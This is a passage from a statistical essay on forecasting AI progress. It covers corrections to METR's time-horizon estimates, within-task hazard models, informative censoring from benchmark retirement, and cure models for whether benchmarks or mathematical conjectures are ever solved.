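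Barry tried to correct for this with SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). The method adds further random errors to the task lengths, refits the curves to see how the horizons change, and extrapolates that trend backwards to estimate the horizons without errors. The correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, from 12 hours to about 7.6, but did not substantially change the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5.

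The correction is very uncertain. When Barry doubled the estimated amount of error in the data, the simulated change in Opus 4.6's horizon ranged from nothing to a 150% increase. Overall, Barry thinks the errors might inflate the best models' horizons enough to justify reducing them by around 30%, but that any reduction from 0% to 60% is possible.

A 30% reduction would roughly cancel the effect of counting failures. If both corrections applied to Opus 4.6, its horizon would be between 10% below and 3% above METR's figure. But counting failures raises horizons generally, while correcting the errors lowers mainly the newest ones and so reduces the estimate of recent growth. A forecaster who counts failures without correcting the errors will probably get a date that is too early.

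### When the suite runs out of long tasks

A model's horizon is easy to estimate when the model succeeds on most short tasks and fails most long ones, but by early 2026 the best models no longer failed most of the long ones. METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is more than twice the length of any task in the suite. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably.

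This is right-censoring of the model's ability. The fitted curve gives Opus 4.6 a success rate of about 37% on a 30-hour task, so even the longest tasks provide little information about the upper limit of its ability. If a model succeeded on every attempt at every task, the likelihood would keep rising as h rose, and the method would give no finite estimate of the horizon.

The interval from 5.3 to 66 hours spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the current pace. That is more than six times the largest shift from counting failures. METR's earlier intervals usually ran from half to twice the estimate, a span of two doublings.

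With so few long tasks, the estimate also depends heavily on choices in the analysis. Barry tried several for Opus 4.6:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's method | 12.0 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 hours |
| Same β for every model | about 8.4 hours |
| Task lengths corrected with SIMEX | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |

Oddly, improving the model's results in the second row lowers its horizon. METR's curve assumes that a capable model almost never fails very short tasks. Opus 4.6 occasionally did, and those failures flatten the whole fitted curve. A flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, and there are no tasks above 30 hours to offset this. Removing the easy failures makes the curve steeper, so it reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

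The third row is the strongest candidate to replace METR's method. Barry left out one family of similar tasks at a time and tested how well each curve predicted the results on that family. The version with a shared β did best. It was also much less sensitive to errors in task lengths, and correcting for them with SIMEX lowered its estimate by only 6%.

The drop in the last row came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five public research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. The simpler explanation is that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at this kind of task, and a few tasks can move a horizon by hours.

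All these estimates are within METR's interval, and most are lower than the original. The changes were smaller for most other models, so these estimates don't show that METR overestimates progress in general. But a forecast that extends the trend from Opus 4.6 depends partly on failures at tasks that take people a few minutes.

METR stopped adding models to this version of the chart after Claude Mythos in May 2026, the same month it warned about measurements above 16 hours. A forecaster can still use such measurements as lower bounds, for instance in a Tobit model.

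For the November update, METR added harder tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours on the ones with answers a program can check. The new tasks raise the limit on the horizons METR can measure but don't remove it. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, so METR needs both harder tasks and people able to complete them.

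The new figure is hard to compare with earlier forecasts. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, close to the 27 hours that METR measured on its new tasks. In March, Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours. That forecast was for the kind of tasks in the old suite, and Cotra doubted that METR could create enough of them to measure a horizon that long. The 27-hour result doesn't settle whether the March forecast was too high. To join the old and new series, a forecaster would need models tested on both sets of tasks.

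Changing the tasks has affected estimates of growth in time horizons before. *METR Time Horizons* reports that estimated growth increased when METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. Some of the difference from the older seven-month doubling time may reflect real acceleration, so the difference doesn't measure only the effect of censoring.

### Does a doubling always mean the same thing?

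The time a task takes humans is only a proxy for how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this proxy by estimating each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI models and comparing it with the task's length. METR assumes that difficulty increases linearly with the logarithm of human time, whereas Nguyen and Fithian use a spline, a flexible curve, which they constrain never to slope downwards. One of their two versions also uses item response theory to allow for differences between tasks of the same length.

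Difficulty rose steadily with task length over most of the range but hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. A tenfold rise in a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore reflects much less improvement than a tenfold rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both versions predicted unseen results better than METR's approach on all 12 measures, though much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. All the curves nearly coincide for the strongest models.

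This doesn't overturn METR's trend. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into human time, the result closely matched METR's horizons after rescaling. They suggest that METR's chart may be a better measure of general ability at software tasks than of time horizons.

The finding is more of a problem for forecasts beyond 30 hours, where nobody has measured the relationship. If difficulty levels off again, models could go from 30 to 300 hours quickly. If it rises steeply, the same step could take years. Cotra gives a reason to expect some levelling off. People can often divide a month-long project into shorter pieces, so an AI that reliably does 80-hour tasks might be able to do much longer ones. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, since dividing a project well can require a view of the whole.

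The choice of trend line adds to the uncertainty. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. All four fitted the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Kwa gives a similar example from the AI Futures timelines model, which predicts when AI will be able to automate coding. Changing the setting for how much harder or easier each successive doubling becomes can move the predicted date from 2028 to 2050, and existing data do little to narrow down that setting. Results on longer tasks, where the curves diverge, would help reduce this uncertainty, but better treatment of failed human attempts would not.

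### The half-life model

Survival analysis has another use with METR's data, which is easy to confuse with the one above. It can estimate how an AI agent's success depends on task length, without using calendar dates. Here, time means progress through a task, measured in human working time, and the event is the agent's failure.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest version in 2025. If an agent has a constant hazard of failing per minute of human work, its chance of completing a task of length t is

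S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of 12 hours would complete half of 12-hour tasks and a quarter of 24-hour tasks. It would have an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours. METR's fitted curve for Opus 4.6 gives an 80% horizon of only about 1.2 hours, so a single constant hazard doesn't describe this model well.

METR's curve can also be read as a log-logistic survival function, S(t). Each attempt shows whether the agent completed a task of length t, but not where it went wrong if it failed. This makes the results current status data, like a single check on whether a benchmark is saturated. The likelihood METR maximises has the same form as the likelihood for current status data, with S(t) for a success and 1 − S(t) for a failure.

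Later researchers fitted Weibull curves, which allow the hazard to rise or fall. The hazard seemed to fall as an agent got further into a task, and in 2026 Ord concluded that agents probably don't have a constant half-life. An agent that had survived the first few hours would then be less likely to fail in the next hour than it was in the first.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curves can't support this conclusion, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. For example, half of all tasks might have a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour and the other half 1 per hour.

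| Task length | Success on easier tasks | Success on harder tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 37% | 64% |
| 2 hours | 82% | 14% | 48% |
| 4 hours | 67% | 2% | 34% |
| 8 hours | 45% | almost 0% | 22% |

The hazard calculated from the averages falls from 0.45 per hour in the first hour to about 0.11 between hours 4 and 8, although no task has a falling hazard. This happens because nearly all the successes at longer lengths come from the easier tasks. Zhao proves that a METR-style curve with a β of 1 or less could always come from a mixture of constant hazards. Opus 4.6's β is about 0.6, so its curve is compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task.

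Repeated attempts at the same task give more information about whether the hazard changes within a task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice in a row on a 1-hour task is as likely as succeeding once on an equally difficult 2-hour task. In the example, both probabilities average 48%. If the hazard rose within a task, two successes on a 1-hour task would be as likely as one success on a task shorter than 2 hours.

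Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that measured the horizon for succeeding in four out of four attempts. If the hazard were constant, this horizon should be a quarter of the ordinary one. It was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4, which would suggest that the hazard rises as an agent gets further into a task.

That interpretation also assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a separate 1-hour task. Zhao tested this in four preregistered experiments with two open reasoning models, using generated tasks in which a program could check each step. In all four experiments, when the tasks asked for twice as many steps, the models did worse on the steps that both versions shared. The longer lists of data in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop.

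Zhao's tasks were artificial, so the size of the drop may not carry over to METR's software tasks. But METR can't detect this kind of problem from results recorded only at the end of a task, however many it collects. To find out whether hazards rise or fall within real tasks, it would need to check agents' work at fixed points during tasks with comparable beginnings.

The choice between a constant hazard and METR's curve matters most for thresholds that require high reliability. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while extending METR's curve for Opus 4.6 gives about 19 seconds. If both 99% horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach any given threshold about 18 months apart. METR's data isn't enough to show which estimate is closer to the true horizon. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about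 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than Time Horizon 1.1 has in total.

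## What if benchmarks are abandoned because of how hard they are?

If people abandon benchmarks because of how hard they are, the Kaplan–Meier estimate can be wrong in either direction. The formula drops a retired benchmark from the count and uses the remaining ones to estimate what would have happened to it. This works only if models would have solved the retired benchmarks at the same rate as others of the same age. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* describes the same assumption in medicine, that censored patients have the same chance of the event as patients still under follow-up. When the assumption fails, statisticians call the censoring informative.

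### Too hard or nearly solved

If testers retire benchmarks on which nobody is making progress, the remaining ones are easier on average. Kaplan–Meier then overestimates how quickly models would have solved the retired benchmarks, and the forecast date is too early. If testers instead retire benchmarks that models are about to solve, the remaining ones are harder and the forecast date is too late. Emura and Chen's *Analysis of Survival Data with Dependent Censoring* describes a medical case of the second kind. Terminally ill patients leave a trial to stay at home, the trial doesn't record their deaths, and the survival curve is too high.

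Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, calculated how large the error can be. They imagined five groups of equal size, with the event happening five times as fast in the fastest group as in the slowest. At a time when the true share without the event was 40%, the Kaplan–Meier estimate was 48% if the fastest groups also dropped out fastest, and 32% if the slowest groups dropped out fastest. Around two-thirds of cases dropped out in both versions. They found large errors only when many cases dropped out and dropping out was strongly related to the event.

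Developers tend to stop reporting a benchmark once their models score highly on it, but benchmarks on which progress has stalled also disappear, often without an announcement. A high score doesn't always mean that a benchmark is nearly solved, because faulty tests can put the threshold for solving it out of reach, as they may have on SWE-bench Verified.

### An example with 100 benchmarks

Suppose 100 benchmarks come out on the same day. By the end of year 2, models have solved 10, and testers then retire 30 of the other 90. By the end of year 5, models have solved 30 of the remaining 60. The estimated share solved within five years depends on what the forecaster assumes about the 30 retired benchmarks.

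| Estimate | Treatment of the 30 retired benchmarks | Share solved by year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative incidence | Not solved while in use | 40% |
| Kaplan–Meier | Half would have been solved, as among those kept | 55% |
| Bounds without assumptions | Anywhere from none to all would have been solved | 40% to 70% |

Kaplan–Meier multiplies the share of benchmarks unsolved at year 2 (90%) by the share of those still in use that models failed to solve afterwards (50%). This gives 45% unsolved and 55% solved. In effect, it counts 15 of the retired benchmarks as solved, in addition to the 40 that models did solve.

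Cumulative incidence is the probability that models solve a benchmark by a given age while it is still in use. Here it is simply 40 out of 100. If some benchmarks are too new to have five years of results, a forecaster can use the Aalen–Johansen estimator:

F̂(t) = Σ Ĝ(tᵢ) × dᵢ/nᵢ, over all solving times tᵢ up to t

Ĝ(tᵢ) is the estimated share of benchmarks that are neither solved nor retired just before tᵢ. As before, dᵢ is the number solved at tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number that were still unsolved and in use. Treating each period as one step gives 1 × 10/100 + 0.6 × 30/60, or 0.40. The other 60% consists of 30 benchmarks that are still unsolved and in use and 30 that were retired unsolved. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* explains that, for patients, this share likewise combines those who have had neither event with those who had the competing event first.

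### Solved while in use, or solved if kept?

The 40% and the 55% measure different risks. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the risk of an event in the world as it is from the risk if competing events were eliminated. Its example is death from prostate cancer, which can't happen to a patient who has already died of heart disease.

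A benchmark's retirement is a competing event when forecasting whether a public leaderboard will list a score above 90% by 2029, so cumulative incidence is the right measure. If the forecast is instead about when AI will be able to do the tasks, retirement is censoring, because it prevents us from observing the answer without changing what models can do. Kaplan–Meier addresses this second kind of forecast. *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* describes the Kaplan–Meier result as the risk of an event if nothing else could happen first.

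Confusing cumulative incidence with the Kaplan–Meier estimate can make AI progress appear to slow down. Suppose models solve 10 of 100 benchmarks, testers retire 30 at year 2, and models then solve half of those that remain. Cumulative incidence is 40%. If testers retire 60 instead, it falls to 25%, although models solve the remaining benchmarks just as quickly. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 55% in both cases.

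The date on which models would have solved a retired benchmark also depends on what keeping it would have involved. Young and colleagues warn that such an estimate needs a well-defined intervention, and nobody can say how doctors would eliminate all other causes of death. Keeping a benchmark could mean that testers run every new model on it, or that developers also keep trying to improve their scores. Models would probably reach the threshold sooner if developers kept trying. For a forecast of general ability, continued testing alone is usually the better definition, since it doesn't depend on developers preparing for a particular test.

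### Tsiatis's result

A forecaster cannot detect informative censoring from the record without further assumptions. *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) proves this for animals exposed to several causes of death, and the proof applies equally to benchmarks that models may solve or testers may retire.

From the record, we can calculate the rates at which models solve and testers retire the benchmarks still in use at each age. If we treat these rates as the hazards of two independent waiting times, one until a benchmark is solved and one until it is retired, the resulting model reproduces exactly the observed numbers of solved and retired benchmarks at every age. A model that assumes independence can therefore always fit the record perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence that the assumption is true.

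Models might have gone on to solve none, 15, or all of the 30 retired benchmarks by year 5, and the record of the 100 benchmarks would be identical in each case. A million benchmarks in the same proportions would leave the same uncertainty.

Tsiatis also gave an example of how wrong the usual estimate can be. Let T be the time to threshold and C the time to retirement, both in years, with

P(T > t and C > c) = e^(−0.1t − 0.2c − 0.02tc)

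The last term makes benchmarks that take longer to solve more likely to be retired early. Setting c to zero gives the true survival function, e^(−0.1t). But among benchmarks still in use at age t, the hazard of being solved is 0.1 + 0.02t, so with unlimited data Kaplan–Meier gives e^(−0.1t − 0.01t²). At ten years, the true share unsolved is 37%, but the estimate is 14%. The estimated median time to solution is 4.7 years instead of 6.9.

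Tsiatis's proof allows the waiting times to follow any curve. *Bootstrap-Aggregated Method-of-Moments Estimation of the Copula Correlation Parameter* (2026) points out that assuming a particular family of curves can make it possible to estimate the dependence. The estimate then relies on choosing the right family, and that choice is hard to justify for benchmarks because nobody has studied how long they last.

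### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

The most cautious response is to report the full range that the data allow. Willems, Beyhum and Van Keilegom (2025), in *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models*, state the bounds that Peterson derived in 1976. In terms of benchmarks, they are

P(solved in use by t) ≤ P(T ≤ t) ≤ P(solved or retired by t)

For the 100 benchmarks at year 5, the bounds are the 40% and 70% in the table. No method can narrow them using these data alone, and random variation between samples adds uncertainty. The gap between the bounds is the share of benchmarks retired by that age, so if testers had retired three instead of 30, the choice of method would hardly matter.

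Slud and Rubinstein offer a way to narrow the range with an explicit assumption. They define a ratio ρ, which compares the hazard for cases that have dropped out with the hazard for cases of the same age still under observation. If ρ is 0.5, models would solve retired benchmarks at half the rate of the others. Since half of the benchmarks in use go unsolved from year 2 to year 5, the share of retired ones that would go unsolved is 0.5^ρ. The total share solved by year 5 is then

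0.40 + 0.30 × (1 − 0.5^ρ)

The table also gives the median time to threshold, assuming a constant hazard from year 2 onwards for the benchmarks in use.

| ρ | Share solved by year 5 | Median time to threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (retired benchmarks are never solved) | 40% | 6.8 years |
| 0.5 | 49% | 5.1 years |
| 1 (Kaplan–Meier) | 55% | 4.5 years |
| 2 | 63% | 4.0 years |
| Infinite (solved as soon as retired) | 70% | 2.8 years |

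The median differs by four years between the two extremes, but by only about a year between ρ values of 0.5 and 2. Slud and Rubinstein narrowed the range similarly with data on 167 men from a prostate cancer study. Fifty-one months into the study, the bounds without assumptions put the survival probability between 17% and 43%. Assuming ρ was between 0.5 and 2 narrowed this to between 26% and 36%.

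It is hard to choose a plausible range for ρ. Ott and colleagues' map of language benchmarks provides a little evidence against values close to zero. No established type of task in the map completely stopped producing new best scores, even though people abandoned many individual benchmarks. Models were therefore still improving at related tasks and might well have improved on the abandoned benchmarks too. But the map omits tasks with very few results, where progress is most likely to have stopped.

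Another approach uses a copula, a function that combines the separate distributions of two waiting times into a joint distribution. According to Emura and Chen, Zheng and Klein showed in 1995 that assuming a particular copula is enough to estimate a survival curve. Their copula-graphic estimator reduces to the Kaplan–Meier estimator if the two waiting times are independent. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (2025) lists the Clayton and Frank copulas as common choices.

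Suppose that in 75% of pairs of the 100 benchmarks, the harder benchmark would be retired first. (Kendall's τ, a standard measure of dependence, is then −0.5.) The estimated share solved by year 5 is 45% with the Clayton copula and 42% with the Frank copula. If the easier benchmark would be retired first in 75% of pairs, both copulas give 68%. In this example, the direction and strength of the dependence affect the estimate much more than the choice of copula does.

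*Recent advances in copula-based methods for dependent censoring* (Crommen, Deresa and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods that estimate the strength of dependence from the data instead of assuming it. These methods require assumptions about the waiting times or the copula. Without good reasons for such assumptions, it is safer to try several strengths of dependence and report how the forecast changes.

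### Weighting the benchmarks that stay in use

If the reasons for retirement are on record, a forecaster can correct for them with inverse-probability-of-censoring weights. The idea is to give more weight to benchmarks that stayed in use despite resembling the retired ones. Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues (2025), in *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands*, describe the method for trials in which patients stop their assigned treatment. The weight for a benchmark is

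w = ∏ 1/(1 − πₖ)

where πₖ is the estimated probability that testers retire it in period k, given its history up to then. A benchmark with a 50% chance of staying in use gets a weight of 2, so that it also represents a similar one that was retired.

Suppose the 90 benchmarks unsolved at year 2 consist of 50 with rising scores and 40 with flat scores.

| Scores by year 2 | Unsolved at year 2 | Retired | Kept | Kept and solved by year 5 | Weight | Estimated number solved |
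|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 50 | 10 | 40 | 28 | 1.25 | 35 |
| Flat | 40 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Adding the 10 benchmarks solved by year 2 gives a weighted estimate of 49%, compared with 55% from Kaplan–Meier. The weighted estimate is lower because testers retired more of the benchmarks with flat scores, which models were less likely to solve.

The forecaster needs the recent history of each benchmark, not just its properties at release. *Revising model for end-stage liver disease from calendar-time cross-sections* addresses the same issue for patients waiting for a liver transplant. Test results collected after a patient joins the list affect both the risk of death and the chance of leaving the list, so the weights must account for them. The equivalents for a benchmark include its latest scores, its known errors and how often people run new models on it.

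Xuan and colleagues list three conditions for the weights to remove the bias: the statistical models must be correct, no unmeasured reason for dropping out can be related to the outcome, and every kind of case must have some chance of staying under observation. Private results could easily violate the second condition. If a developer drops a benchmark because an unreleased model has nearly solved it, the public scores will not show the reason.

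The third condition fails if testers retire every benchmark with flat scores, because none remain to represent the retired ones. If testers kept only one of the 40, it would have a weight of 40, and solving it would raise the estimated share solved by 40 percentage points. Xuan and colleagues warn that extreme weights like this lead to very wide confidence intervals.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers set rules for retirement and revision in advance. This would help forecasters by making the reasons for retirement public. But a strict rule, such as retiring every benchmark on which the top models are indistinguishable, would leave no similar benchmarks in use to compare with the retired ones. Testers could avoid this by continuing to run a random selection of the benchmarks that meet the rule. Medical researchers have no equivalent option because, as Young and colleagues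 note, they can't randomly decide which patients will die of another cause.

### Running new models on retired benchmarks

The best remedy is to collect the missing results, which testers could do by running newer models on a random sample of abandoned benchmarks. Medical researchers do the equivalent when they trace some of the patients who dropped out of a study. *Double Sampling for Informatively Missing Data* calls this double sampling.

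*Sampling-Based Approaches to Improve Estimation of Mortality among Patient Dropouts* (Yiannoutsos, An and colleagues, 2008) shows how much accounting for dropouts can change a mortality estimate. The study covered 8,977 adults in an HIV programme in western Kenya, 3,624 of whom had missed clinic visits. Outreach workers looked for 1,143 of the dropouts and found out whether 621 were alive.

| Estimate | Deaths within one year of enrolment |
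|---|---|
| Only deaths that the clinics already knew about | 1.7% |
| Deaths found by outreach workers added | 2.8% |
| Traced patients weighted to represent all dropouts | 9.2% to 9.9%, depending on the method |

Adding the newly discovered deaths wasn't enough, because most dropouts remained untraced. On average, each traced patient had to represent about six dropouts. Even the weighted figures could be wrong if the patients outreach workers couldn't find died at a different rate from those they found.

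Suppose testers choose 10 of the 30 retired benchmarks at random and run models from the following three years on them. If those models solve three, the best estimate is that they would have solved nine of the 30, which brings the total to 49% of the 100 benchmarks. Adding the three solutions to the data and leaving the 20 untested benchmarks censored at year 2 would instead give a Kaplan–Meier estimate of 52%. With only 10 benchmarks tested, a 95% interval for the total runs from 43% to 57%. That is less than half as wide as the 40% to 70% range, and it requires no assumption about why testers retired the benchmarks.

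If older models are still available, testers can also reconstruct the date a benchmark was solved by running successive models on it and finding the first that reaches the threshold. If only the latest model is available and it succeeds, the solution date lies between the last failed attempt and that model's release. If it fails, the benchmark is still unsolved, and its observation time extends to that model's release.

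Retired benchmarks can be harder to run fairly than current ones, because their questions may have ended up in training data and the software they need may no longer work. Testers would have to check a sample of questions for errors and contamination before treating a new score as evidence of ability.

### When a new version replaces the old one

Testers can also end a record by changing the benchmark. A new version may have different tasks, scoring or rules about tools, which may change which models reach the threshold. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't capture such revisions, so a benchmark they list as five years old could contain much newer questions.

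The best way to find out whether the event has changed is to run the same models on both versions. If the scores differ by no more than they do between repeated runs, and the same models pass the threshold, a forecaster can treat the versions as one benchmark and keep the original release date. For example, if the maintainers correct a typing error four years after release and models solve the benchmark a year later, the time to threshold is still five years.

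When the scores do differ, testers may still be able to link the versions. If the new version is a subset of the old questions and testers kept each model's answers, they can recalculate every old score on that subset. This would work for Humanity's Last Exam and HLE-Diamond if all the Diamond questions come unchanged from the original and the stored answers were produced under the same rules.

A forecaster can convert a threshold from the old version of a benchmark to the new one by using the scores of several models tested on both versions. Suppose three models scored 70%, 80% and 90% on the old version and 55%, 70% and 85% on the new one. On a straight line through these pairs, a threshold of 95% on the old version corresponds to 92.5% on the new one. This assumes that the relationship continues above the highest tested score and that both versions measure the same skill. If the models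 rank differently on the two versions, no single conversion will work well.

When scores on two versions of a benchmark can't be reliably linked, each version needs its own record. Ott and colleagues, for example, show separate score histories for the two versions of VQA, a test of answering questions about images. The old version stays in the data until models solve it or testing stops, and the new one starts from its own release date. If testers revised the benchmark because progress had stalled, the old version's censoring is informative, and it has all the same problems as a retired benchmark.

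Giving a new version of a benchmark the original's start date can make benchmarks seem to last much longer than they do. Suppose version 1 comes out in January 2018 and models solve it in January 2021. A harder version 2 comes out in January 2022, and models solve it in January 2024. The true times to threshold are three years and two years. A forecaster who treats them as one benchmark and uses only the final solution would record six years, four of which passed before version 2 existed.

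Sometimes a forecaster has a good reason to measure age from the original release, such as studying how long a type of task has been in use. Version 2 then needs delayed entry, which means it joins the benchmarks at risk at age four and leaves at age six. It doesn't count in the denominator when models solve other benchmarks before age four.

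## Can the data separate "never" from "not yet"?

The data usually can't separate "never" from "not yet". They can show that AI will never solve some benchmarks only if they cover a much longer period than AI takes to solve the others, and most AI benchmarks are too new for that. Open problems in mathematics have far longer records, but even those were a poor guide to what AI would never solve. In 2026, AI settled a question that had been open for 80 years and helped prove a conjecture that had been open for 167 years.

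### A curve that levels off

In some cancer trials the survival curve stops falling because the treatment has cured some of the patients. Statisticians describe such data with a mixture cure model:

S(t) = p + (1 − p)S₀(t)

For benchmarks, p is the cure fraction, the share that AI will never solve, and S₀(t) is the probability that a solvable benchmark is still unsolved at age t. If p is 0.3 and half of the solvable benchmarks are unsolved after three years, S(3) is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.65. As AI solves the remaining solvable benchmarks, the curve levels off at p. In statistical models like the one in *A 2-step estimation procedure for semiparametric mixture cure models* (2022), p and S₀ can depend on different properties of each case. The share of faulty questions in a benchmark might affect whether AI can ever solve it, while the benchmark's subject might affect how long that takes.

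The natural estimate of p is the height at which the Kaplan–Meier curve levels off. For the ten invented benchmarks used earlier, that was 0.405. But every value of p from 0 to 0.405 fits the same curve equally well, because for each of them

S₀(t) = (S(t) − p)/(1 − p)

is a valid survival function over the ages observed. If p is 0.405, models had solved every solvable benchmark by year 3. If p is 0.2, about a quarter of the solvable ones were still unsolved then. If p is 0, models will eventually solve them all. Sampling error aside, the height of the curve is only an upper limit on p.

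In this example, the flat stretch from year 3 to year 5 also rests on only two benchmarks, which together contribute three years of observation. At a constant hazard of 0.2 a year, there is a 55% chance that both would stay unsolved throughout that time, even if both were solvable. If a model solved the older one next month, the Kaplan–Meier curve would drop to zero, and the estimate of p would fall from 40% to zero.

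### How long is long enough?

The statisticians Maller and Zhou worked out the condition in the 1990s. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) explains that the height of the curve converges on the true p only if the longest possible follow-up is at least as long as the longest time a solvable case can take. If follow-up is shorter than that, adding more benchmarks of the same ages doesn't help.

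If the hazard is constant, a solvable benchmark can take any length of time to be solved, so the condition never holds exactly. A forecaster might instead use the age by which models would have solved 99% of the solvable benchmarks. With a mean wait of five years, that age is 23 years.

Assuming a shape for S₀ makes it possible to estimate p from a shorter record, but the estimate then depends mostly on that assumption. The table compares a model in which no benchmarks are impossible and the hazard is a constant 0.2 a year with one in which 30% are impossible and the rest have a hazard of 0.345 a year.

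| Years since release | Unsolved if none are impossible | Unsolved if 30% are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 80% |
| 2 | 67% | 65% |
| 3 | 55% | 55% |
| 10 | 14% | 32% |
| 20 | 2% | 30% |

For the first three years, the curves are never more than 3 points apart. With 100 benchmarks, the margin of error after one year is about 8 points either way.

Statisticians have also devised tests of whether follow-up is long enough, but these can give false reassurance. One of Maller and Zhou's tests counts the events N in a window just before the flat stretch and of the same length, then computes (1 − N/n)ⁿ, where n is the number of cases. A value below 0.05 is taken to mean that follow-up is sufficient. The ten benchmarks have a flat stretch of two years, and models solved four of them in the two years before it, so the value is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. The benchmarks pass the test easily, although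 the flat stretch could well be due to chance. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes* (2023) found in simulations that a later version of the test also gave too many false positives, especially when follow-up was longer. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) warns that judging the curve by eye instead can lead researchers to overestimate the cure fraction.

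A newer method, RECeUS, checks both that the estimated p is clearly above zero and that few solvable cases remain unsolved at the end of follow-up. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) points out that this only assesses follow-up at the observed endpoint, and doesn't estimate how much would be enough. In the right-hand column of the table, 36% of the solvable benchmarks are still unsolved at year 3, so a three-year record would be too short even if the cure model were correct.

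### Impossible as scored, or just hard?

Reading a benchmark's questions is often an easier way to find out whether it is impossible than waiting to see if it gets solved. Checking 59 randomly chosen questions and finding no wrong official answers rules out an error rate above 5% with 95% confidence, so such errors are unlikely to put a 95% threshold out of reach. A human score at or above the threshold, on the same tasks and with the same scoring, is even better evidence that the threshold is attainable.

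A task can be impossible because of what its scorer accepts. One of the unsolved problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half of the columns. A program checks each proposed solution. When Epoch AI set the problem, nobody knew whether such a matrix existed. If none exists, no model can pass the check, though a model might still prove that none exists.

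Hilbert's tenth problem shows how much a benchmark's wording can matter. In 1900, David Hilbert asked for a method of deciding whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such method exists, so a benchmark that requires finding the method is impossible, while one that requires only settling the question was met after 70 years. In October 2026, an OpenAI model settled the corresponding question for fractions.

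Errors in the list can also make a solved problem look unsolved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online database of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how two enthusiasts announced an AI solution to Problem 333, then learned that Erdős had resolved it in a 1977 paper. A team led by Google DeepMind searched 700 conjectures marked as open and found forgotten solutions to nine. In a cure model, all nine would have counted as evidence that some problems are never solved.

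### What the old conjectures seemed to show

Mathematics is a better test case than most benchmarks because mathematicians keep track of famous problems while they are open. In 2010, Arbesman and Courtland estimated in *New Scientist* that the P versus NP problem had about a 50% chance of being solved by 2024. This is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. But they based their estimate only on how long 18 solved problems had taken, and left out problems that were still open.

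Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, 60 solved and 84 open. They found that a constant hazard of 0.01 a year, or a mean wait of 100 years, fit most of the data reasonably well, and they put the chance for P versus NP at 41%.

That figure matches the chance of a solution within 53 years of 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. But by 2012, 41 of those years had passed without a solution. At the same hazard rate, the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 years was 1 − e^(−0.12), or only 11%, and the problem was still unsolved at the end of 2024.

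Hisano and Sornette could not determine the shape of the curve. A lognormal distribution fitted about as well as a constant hazard, but the lognormal leaves 4.7% of conjectures unsolved after 500 years, while the constant hazard leaves 0.7%. The uncertainty arises partly because the number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, so few in the record are old enough to show a long wait. Hisano and Sornette also suspected that the record was missing many conjectures solved within a few decades, because problems tend to become famous by resisting attempts to solve them.

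The research group AI Impacts made a similar estimate with the Kaplan–Meier formula. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports a half-life of 117 years, or a hazard of about 0.006 a year, and warns that people may be more likely to remember old conjectures that were solved. The survival curve reaches zero at 750 years because the longest wait on the list ended in a solution. Taken literally, this would make p zero, but that result depends on a single very old problem.

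### Thirty-two problems in six months

At these two hazard rates, the expected number of solutions to 100 open problems in half a year is between 0.3 and 0.5. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 solutions among the 100 most-discussed problems in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than the total for the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four.

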